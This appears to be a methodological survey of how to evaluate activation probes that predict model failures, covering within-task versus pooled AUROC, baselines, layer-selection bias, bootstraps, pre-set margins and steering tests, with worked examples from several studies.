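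To test activations, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with ten attempts at each of the same 500 programming tasks. They replayed the recorded tokens, stored the activations at four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and fitted linear probes, keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of every split. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn beat chance after correction for multiple tests, with an AUROC of 0.551 on Qwen.

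Linear probes could recover other information from the activations, including the code repository and, almost perfectly, how long the run had been going. Length was a strong shortcut. A baseline using three measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe on Laguna at all four points, by 0.03 to 0.09, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50, which is chance.

For Laguna, 142 tasks had both outcomes and runs short enough to replay, which gave the study an 80% chance of detecting a true within-task AUROC of about 0.554. A strong early signal is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed one with an AUROC of 0.53.

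These results seem to conflict with Ruan and colleagues, whose probes were already informative after an agent's first round. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early success may come from task difficulty. That could explain the conflict, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so only a within-task analysis of Ruan and colleagues' runs could show whether it does. Either way, Ruan and colleagues saved tokens by stopping runs early.

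The signal is stronger in some conditions. Among Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the behaviour-based AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Both figures cover the same runs, so the rise isn't due to short runs dropping out. Failures are also easier to predict in weaker agents. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

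Reading a run at a fixed fraction of its length, instead of after a fixed number of turns, can create a false early signal of failure. The 25% point is known only after the run ends, and failed runs tend to have different lengths from successful ones, so the position of that point can carry information about the outcome. One published monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% point, but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

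In simulations based on Laguna's runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that stopping bad attempts after five turns solved more tasks only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

### Rebuilding a published result

A 2025 study by Joey David reported that a probe on a reasoning model's first few tokens predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, using one answer per problem. Bulut re-examined this finding using repeated attempts at the same problem. The rebuilt experiment used public data that included 256 answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to each of 128 mathematics problems.

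The pooled score came from eight answers per problem. The within-problem score used all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems where both outcomes were common enough:

| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the probe matches the published result when it compares answers to different problems but performs at chance when it compares answers to the same problem. The 95% interval for the within-problem figure is 0.466 to 0.527, so any signal is small on average. The pooled score also falls as the model writes more, whereas we would expect it to rise if the probe were detecting how the attempt was going. Bulut attributes the fall to information about the question that is still present in the first tokens and fades as the reasoning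 continues.

A probe trained on many problems at once mostly learns what distinguishes the problems, so it might overlook a signal within each problem. After seeing the main results, Bulut checked this by subtracting each problem's average activations before training a new probe. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32.

Separate probes for each problem gave stronger results, predicting failure in three of the 22 problems after four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. When the labels were shuffled, the highest AUROC across the 22 problems never exceeded 0.76. In two of the three problems, the failed answers were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

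Failures were rare in all three problems, at 7% to 19% of attempts. The three problems together account for 84 of the 2,178 failures, so their high scores add only about 0.013 to an average weighted by failures. Someone who studies rare failures should therefore look at the score for each problem as well as the average.

### A signal that survives with the question fixed

The clearest positive result comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Its test on the harder puzzles included 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline of token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. Scoring every answer with a probe that hadn't trained on that puzzle gave 237 pairs, and the right answer scored higher in 71% of them.

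Difficulty can't explain this result, but how early each answer reaches its conclusion might. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others. It seems to detect that the model is about to answer too soon, which would be useful but is narrower than detecting whether the reasoning is sound in general. The researchers ran this check after seeing the main result.

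The signal is also present in the text. A simple word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, slightly more often than the probe. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show that the information is only in the activations. Showing that also requires a baseline that uses the same words as the probe.

The result hasn't yet held up elsewhere. On GSM8K the probe was right in 53% of 253 pairs, and on a sister model given the same puzzles it was right in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include 50%. The sister model often used its first tokens to invent extra answer options, so the probe had little reasoning to read.

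*The Knowing-Saying Gap* holds the problem fixed by giving a model two versions of a multi-step arithmetic problem that differ only in whether one earlier result is correct. The planted wrong value might be off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The probe detected these errors almost perfectly in all five model variants tested, while the best of six measures of output confidence had an AUROC of only 0.694. The models almost never expressed doubt in words.

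The probe generalised to new problems and new types of error. Its scores barely changed when the training and test sets had no problems in common. When the researchers left one type of error out of the training data, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91.

This is good evidence that activations can contain information about an error that confidence doesn't reveal. But the error was in the text given to the model, where a person or a calculator could have found it, and the paper has no text-based baseline. The same probe was also near chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

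That near-chance score is based on little data. The accuracy figures imply 86 problems per model, and the planted errors typically lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, a net loss of about three to seven right answers. If seven of the 86 answers had changed, the AUROC of random scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a moderately useful failure probe could also have scored near chance.

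## Reading and reporting a gap above baseline

Suppose a paper reports a probe with 88% accuracy on the 1,000 prompts in categories A, B and C. Always predicting success is right 69% of the time, so the probe is 19 points above that baseline. Predicting the most common outcome in each prompt's category is right 85% of the time, which accounts for 16 of the 19 points and leaves a gap of 3.

| Category | Prompts | Baseline right | Probe right | Gap within category | Share of headroom | Points added to overall gap |
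|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 490 (98%) | 490 (98%) | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 300 | 180 (60%) | 207 (69%) | 9 points | 22.5% | 2.7 |
| C | 200 | 180 (90%) | 183 (91.5%) | 1.5 points | 15% | 0.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 880 (88%) | 3 points | 20% | 3 |

The share of headroom is the gap divided by the headroom, here 3/15. It is also the fraction by which the probe reduces the baseline's errors, here from 150 to 120.

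Almost all of the gap comes from B. In A, which contains half the prompts, the probe never predicts failure, so it misses all ten failures.

### Where the probe and the baseline disagree

The probe and the category guess make the same prediction for 892 of the 1,000 prompts, and those prompts can't affect the gap. It depends entirely on the other 108, where the probe switched to the opposite prediction:

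| Category | Probe switches to | Right | Wrong | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Failure | 60 | 33 | 27 | 0.007 |
| C | Success | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.61 |
| All | – | 69 | 39 | 30 | 0.005 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test. If the probe and the baseline were equally accurate, each switch would be as likely to be right as wrong, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 69 to 39 would then occur about 0.5% of the time. (This assumes that the category guesses were fixed before the test, using the training data.)

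With r right switches, w wrong ones and n prompts, the standard error of the gap is

√(r + w − (r − w)²/n) / n.

The standard error of the gap here is 1.03 points, so the overall gap is about 3 ± 2 points with 95% confidence. A common mistake is to compute a separate error for each accuracy and combine them as if the probe and the baseline had been tested on different prompts. That would give 3 ± 3 points, which includes zero.

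C alone shows no measurable gap in accuracy, since nine right switches and six wrong ones could easily be luck. But only 20 of C's 200 prompts succeed, so 15 random switches would typically be right only once or twice, and the chance of nine or more being right is less than one in a million. A probe can therefore carry information about a category without being measurably more accurate there than the baseline.

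### Points, shares and relative gains

The same result can sound very different depending on the measure and the baseline:

| Measure | Against the pooled baseline (69%) | Against the per-category baseline (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 19 points | 3 points |
| Share of headroom | 61% | 20% |
| Relative gain in accuracy | 28% | 3.5% |

A gap in percentage points is the easiest to check, but it shrinks when failures are rare. If a model fails on 3% of prompts, always predicting success is 97% accurate. A probe that is 97.6% accurate beats this baseline by only 0.6 points, although that is 20% of the headroom, the distance between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The share of headroom makes results with different baselines comparable, but it is unstable when there is little headroom. With 30 failures in 1,000 prompts, one more correct answer raises it by more than 3 percentage points.

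The share is also calculated as if a probe could reach 100% accuracy. A probe that reads only the end of the prompt can't distinguish between attempts at the same prompt, so its highest possible accuracy may be below 100%. If so, the share understates how close the probe came to that maximum.

**Chance-corrected accuracy** uses the same formula with random guessing as the baseline. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained linear probes on six small models that take images and text. Some probes counted pedestrians or traffic barrels, from zero to four, so guessing scored 20%. Others chose between two answers, such as left or right, so guessing scored 50%. To compare them, the researchers computed

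(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

and replaced negative results with zero. A raw accuracy of 74% becomes about 68% on the counting task but only 48% on a two-way task.

Replacing negative results with zero hides scores below chance and makes useless probes look slightly useful. On a two-way test with 100 images, guessing would average about 0.04 instead of 0, because results below chance would no longer fully offset those above it.

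Theodoridis and colleagues describe their formula as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement. That holds for their data because every answer is equally common. In general, the chance accuracy used in kappa depends on how often the probe predicts each outcome and how often each outcome occurs. The probe with 88% accuracy predicts failure for 278 of the 1,000 prompts, and 310 actually fail, so its chance accuracy is 0.278 × 0.31 + 0.722 × 0.69, or 58.4%. Its kappa is (0.88 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584) = 0.71.

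Guessing from the category alone gives a kappa of 0.61 on these prompts, and the probe's kappa of 0.71, which many readers would call substantial, is 0.10 higher. Kappa corrects for how common failures are overall, but not for what the probe gains by recognising the category.

### A relative gain needs both scores

The robot study that reported an accuracy "up to 149%" above a majority baseline shows how much a relative gain can hide. The probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* is a small recurrent network, which reads a robot model's activations step by step and predicts the type of failure. These are the scores behind four of its relative gains:

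| Test | Baseline | Probe | Gap | Relative gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 14.3% | 35.6% | 21.3 points | 149% | 25% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 14.3% | 25.5% | 11.2 points | 79% | 13% |
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 20.0% | 54.3% | 34.3 points | 171% | 43% |
| Real robot, new tasks | 20.0% | 21.7% | 1.7 points | 8% | 2% |

A probe that is 149% better than the baseline is still wrong about most types of failure. The two simulation rows also come from the best of three ways of dividing the tasks. For the other two ways, the gains over the baseline on new tasks were 58% and 42%.

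The study scores balanced accuracy, so the majority baseline is no better than random guessing. Always naming the most common of the seven types scores 100% on that type and 0% on the other six, which averages 1/7, or 14.3%. In ordinary accuracy, the same guess would score 37% on the simulated failures and 57% on the real robot's failures, which is the most common type's share of each set.

When majority guessing is less accurate than random guessing, random guessing is the fairer baseline. In one study, a probe that could name three of seven types scored 56.3% on simulated tasks that required a new skill. The study reports this as a relative gain of 44% over the majority baseline of 39.0%. Naming three types at random would score 42.9%, which reduces the relative gain to 31%. On new real-robot tasks, the probe scored 70.4%, which is 38 percentage points above the majority baseline of 32.6%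 but only 10 points above random guessing at 60.0%.

### Picking the best layer inflates the gap

Reporting only the highest test score across layers inflates the gap by chance, because the baseline is usually a single score rather than the best of several. The size of this effect varies a lot between studies.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much the best reported score depends on the data used to choose the layer. It tested models for recordings of brain activity, in 36 combinations of model, dataset and trained or random weights. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, a middle layer had seemed to beat the model's output but scored below it when the layer was chosen on validation data. An error of 0.034 would be enough to create the whole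 3-point gap in the A, B and C example.

The effect was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers of each model for information about the characters in words. To get a fairer score, it tested each fold with the layer that had done best on the other two folds. The highest test score from any layer exceeded this fairer score by only 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task. Picking the highest score matters less when the test set is large or when neighbouring layers score almost the same. In Carmichael's study of text prediction, for example, the three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 in partial correlation.

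A check for this bias has to repeat the choice that might have caused it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that its choice of settings did not inflate its AUROCs, because a stricter procedure changed them by 0.005 for one model and by 0.026 in the opposite direction for another. But that comparison covered only the choice of how many dimensions the probe could use, so it is weak evidence about the choice of layer.

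**Nested cross-validation** is one way to avoid choosing a probe's layer from its test scores. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used it to test a probe that predicts whether a model's code will work, on 444 programming tasks. In each of 50 random splits, an inner round of cross-validation on the training tasks chose the layer and the penalty on large weights before the study scored the probe on the held-out tasks. A table of every layer's test score can still show how the signal changes through the model, as long as nobody uses it to choose the layer.

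Choosing between kinds of probe needs the same care. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether a researcher's set of methods would improve with the addition of probes on sparse autoencoders, which re-encode activations as a long list of mostly zero values. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the method with the best validation AUROC and reported its test AUROC. The sparse autoencoder probes were chosen on 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test AUROC. If the researchers had chosen methods by test AUROC, adding even useless methods could never have lowered the average.

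### Related examples and repeated tests

A leaky split can change a conclusion even when it barely changes the headline score. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied two versions of the reasoning model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave them about 36,000 hard mathematics problems, usually with four attempts at each. Their main split kept all attempts at a problem together, in either the training or the validation data. For comparison, they split the attempts at random, so 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with the training data.

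On the smaller model, the leaky random split raised the probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers only from 0.814 to 0.817. The study also measured whether the probe missed some kinds of wrong answer more often than others. After controls, one such difference was 3.7 percentage points with the proper split and 8.5 with the random split. The researchers had decided in advance to count only differences above 8 points, so this one would have counted only because of the leak.

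Testing many categories, layers or baselines also raises the chance of finding a false gap. If 20 categories have no real gap and a researcher runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. **Holm's correction** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. In the example, B's p-value of 0.007 is below 0.025 and passes, while C's 0.61 fails.

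A gap can be only barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, compared a probe that detects wrong answers with five measures of the model's uncertainty. The probe's AUROC was 0.610, and the best of the five reached 0.569. The p-value was 0.009, just under Holm's first threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.010. One more baseline would have lowered that threshold to 0.0083, below the p-value.

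### Resampling prompts, or whole tasks

McNemar's test works for accuracy, but AUROC has no right and wrong switches to count. A **paired bootstrap** works for any score:

1. Draw n prompts at random from the n test prompts, allowing repeats.
2. Score the probe and the baseline on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat a thousand times or more.
4. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

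Using the same draw for both scores has the same benefit as testing both on the same folds.

When the data include several attempts at each task, a **clustered bootstrap** resamples whole tasks, each with all its attempts. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the example were 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and the probe's gains and losses had a correlation of 0.2 within a task. The correction for repeated attempts would increase the margin of error by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The gap would then be 3 ± 3.4 points, a range that includes zero.

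Both bootstraps keep the trained probe fixed, so they leave out the variation that a new training set or random seed would cause. Researchers can also retrain the probe several times and report the spread. Subhnil and colleagues did this with five random seeds for most of their probes, and resampled whole problems for most of their intervals. Neither bootstrap can correct for choosing the layer on the test data.

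### A margin fixed in advance

Before evaluating their probes, Subhnil and colleagues decided to count a gap only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.05 above the strongest baseline that used no activations, and the interval for the gap excluded zero.

Their probe for detecting wrong answers failed this test. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model rechecked its work. The gap on the smaller model was 0.035 (interval 0.032 to 0.039), which was almost certainly real but clearly too small to pass.

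The verdict depended on how strong a baseline the researchers built. Their text classifier was a set of decision trees. A logistic regression on the same 11 features scored only 0.755 and 0.738. The probe would have scored 0.059 and 0.071 higher than that baseline and passed on both models.

Another classifier came very close to the margin. The researchers had restarted the model from many points in each wrong attempt to see whether it could still reach the right answer. Some attempts had no real chance from the start, and others lost it partway through. The classifier classified each problem by which kind of failure it had produced. Its input came from transcoders, which approximate parts of the model with very many features, most of them inactive.

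| Model | Classifier | Strongest baseline | Gap | Same classifier on ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.049 | 0.580 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.055 | 0.646 |

The larger model passed under the rule and the smaller one failed. The researchers reported those outcomes, but they don't claim that the two models differ. Reordering the rows of the data could move a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01, ten times the amount by which the smaller model missed. They repeated the cross-validation six times on each model, and every interval excluded zero and included the 0.05 margin. Both models therefore had a gap, but the results don't show whether it exceeds the margin on either one.

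The last column gives another reason for caution. On ordinary activations, the same classifier did worse than the baseline that used no activations. The researchers suspect that the transcoders did better partly because they are far wider, but they didn't test a random encoding of the same width.

A margin can apply to the estimated gap, as it did here, or to the lower end of its interval, which is much stricter. In the A, B and C example, the estimated gap of 3 points would meet a 2-point margin, but the lower end of the interval, 1 point, would not. Showing with 95% confidence that a 3-point gap exceeds 2 points would take about 4,100 prompts.

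### Losing to a rule about length

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the exact step at which an attempt became hopeless. They compared their probes with a rule that uses only the attempt's length and always picks the point the same fraction of the way through. This is a good guess because that step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one.

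A probe trained on the smaller model to locate the fatal step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of 2,289 test attempts, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs, but those runs shared the same test attempts, so they are much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be. The interval for the gap was −2.6 to +1.4 points, so the probe could still have a small advantage.

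There are signs of a gap above baseline. The probe was right and the rule wrong in about a sixth of the attempts, and the reverse happened about as often. With one way of weighting the training data, averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points (interval 0.2 to 5.0). With the other, the gap was 1.7 points and the interval included zero. On the larger model, the only probe tested scored 42.9% and the rule scored 50.3%.

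Most of these probes were small transformers, so the limits of a linear classifier don't explain their failure. But the researchers stored the activations incorrectly, so for about half of the attempts, the probe read a position in an earlier step instead of the final one. The labels were also rough, since they came from only 8 or 16 restarts at each point tested. A better probe of the same model might still find the step.

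Without the length rule, 46% would have looked impressive, because there are many steps to choose from. Neither a coin toss nor a majority baseline over categories would have revealed the shortcut.

### From decoding to use

A gap that survives these checks shows that the outcome can be decoded from the activations. To find out whether the model uses this information when it answers, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

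Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of a set of medical exam questions ten times. Liu labelled wrong answers "overthinking" if the model got that question right at least 60% of the time. A language model sorted most of the other wrong answers into missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. A classifier on the activations at the end of each answer distinguished the three types with 51.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 34.6% with shuffled labels.

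A simpler probe, which only separated overthinking from the other errors, was 71.6% accurate. The majority baseline was 66.7%, so the gap was 4.9 points, or 15% of the headroom. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 62.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy.

The choice of baseline also affects one of Liu's arguments. A probe that read the end of the question, before the answer began, scored 54.4%. Liu takes the drop from 71.6% as confirmation that the signal arises while the model is answering. But always guessing the majority class scored 50% on that test and 66.7% on the other. On balanced accuracy, where this guess scores 50% on both tests, the drop is 8 points instead of 17, so the evidence for Liu's conclusion is weaker, though the conclusion may still be right.

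Liu then tried to correct the errors by **steering**, or adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. None of the 29 versions reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three versions that Liu examined in full, so it wasn't simply too weak to matter. The same code also successfully steered the model's refusals, which is a useful positive control.

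Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, fixing 131 answers and spoiling 177 (McNemar's test, p = 0.010). Removing ten random directions instead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. Liu concludes that the overthinking direction overlaps with something the model needs to answer correctly, and notes that it may itself be part of the model's reasoning. The evidence that this direction is special is weaker than the p-value suggests, because it rests on a comparison with only ten random directions. If removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy more than removing any of those ten, the rank-based p-value would be 1/11, or about 0.09.

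Liu's probe found a signal that fixed steering couldn't exploit, but that doesn't prove the model ignores it. A more flexible method, a small network trained to adjust the activations, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104. That gain (p = 0.025) would not remain significant after correction for all the methods Liu tried.

Steering along a probe's direction has worked in other settings. When Theodoridis and colleagues steered their models with the weights of their probes, a pedestrian disappeared from one description of a street, and a single traffic barrel became two in another. Steering didn't work for the orientation of a pedestrian or bicycle, which the probes had also detected poorly. In *Legible Failures*, it did produce a shift toward the probe's answer. These results show only that a direction can influence the output. Removing the direction, and comparing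 the effect with that of removing random directions, is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

A probe can be useful without any of this. If Llama declined to answer the 40% of questions where Liu's probe had the lowest confidence, its accuracy on the questions it did answer would rise by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

### What to report

| Item | What to print | Misreading it prevents |
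|---|---|---|
| Failures by category | Test prompts and failures: A 10 of 500, B 120 of 300, C 180 of 200 | Taking a result from a handful of failures as firm |
| Pooled baseline | 69%, from the same prompts as the probe's score | Comparing 88% with a coin toss |
| Per-category baseline | 85%, with the grouping and the data that set the guesses | Crediting the probe with insight into errors when it recognises the category |
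| Probe score by category | 98%, 69% and 91.5%, with AUROC for each | Assuming that the probe works equally well everywhere |
| Question-only baseline | Its features, its type of classifier and its score on the same folds | Taking the difficulty of the question for a sign of how this attempt is going |
| Shuffled labels | Number of shuffles, average and highest score, with the layer chosen afresh each time | Taking luck or a wide search for a signal |
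| Random projection or untrained network | What the researcher randomised, the size of the vectors and the tuned penalty | Crediting the model's training with something readable from its input |
| Gap with interval | 3 points, 95% interval 1 to 5, and whether the bootstrap drew prompts or tasks | Taking noise for an improvement |
| Relative gain or share of headroom | Both accuracies beside it: 88% and 85% | Taking a large percentage for a large gain |
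| Split and choices | What stayed on one side of the split, which data chose the layer, and the number of comparisons | Taking the best of many attempts for a typical one |
| Margin | The smallest gap that matters, and when the researchers set it | Taking a detectable gap for an important one |
| Intervention | Change in the model's accuracy, next to random directions | Assuming that the model uses whatever a probe can read |
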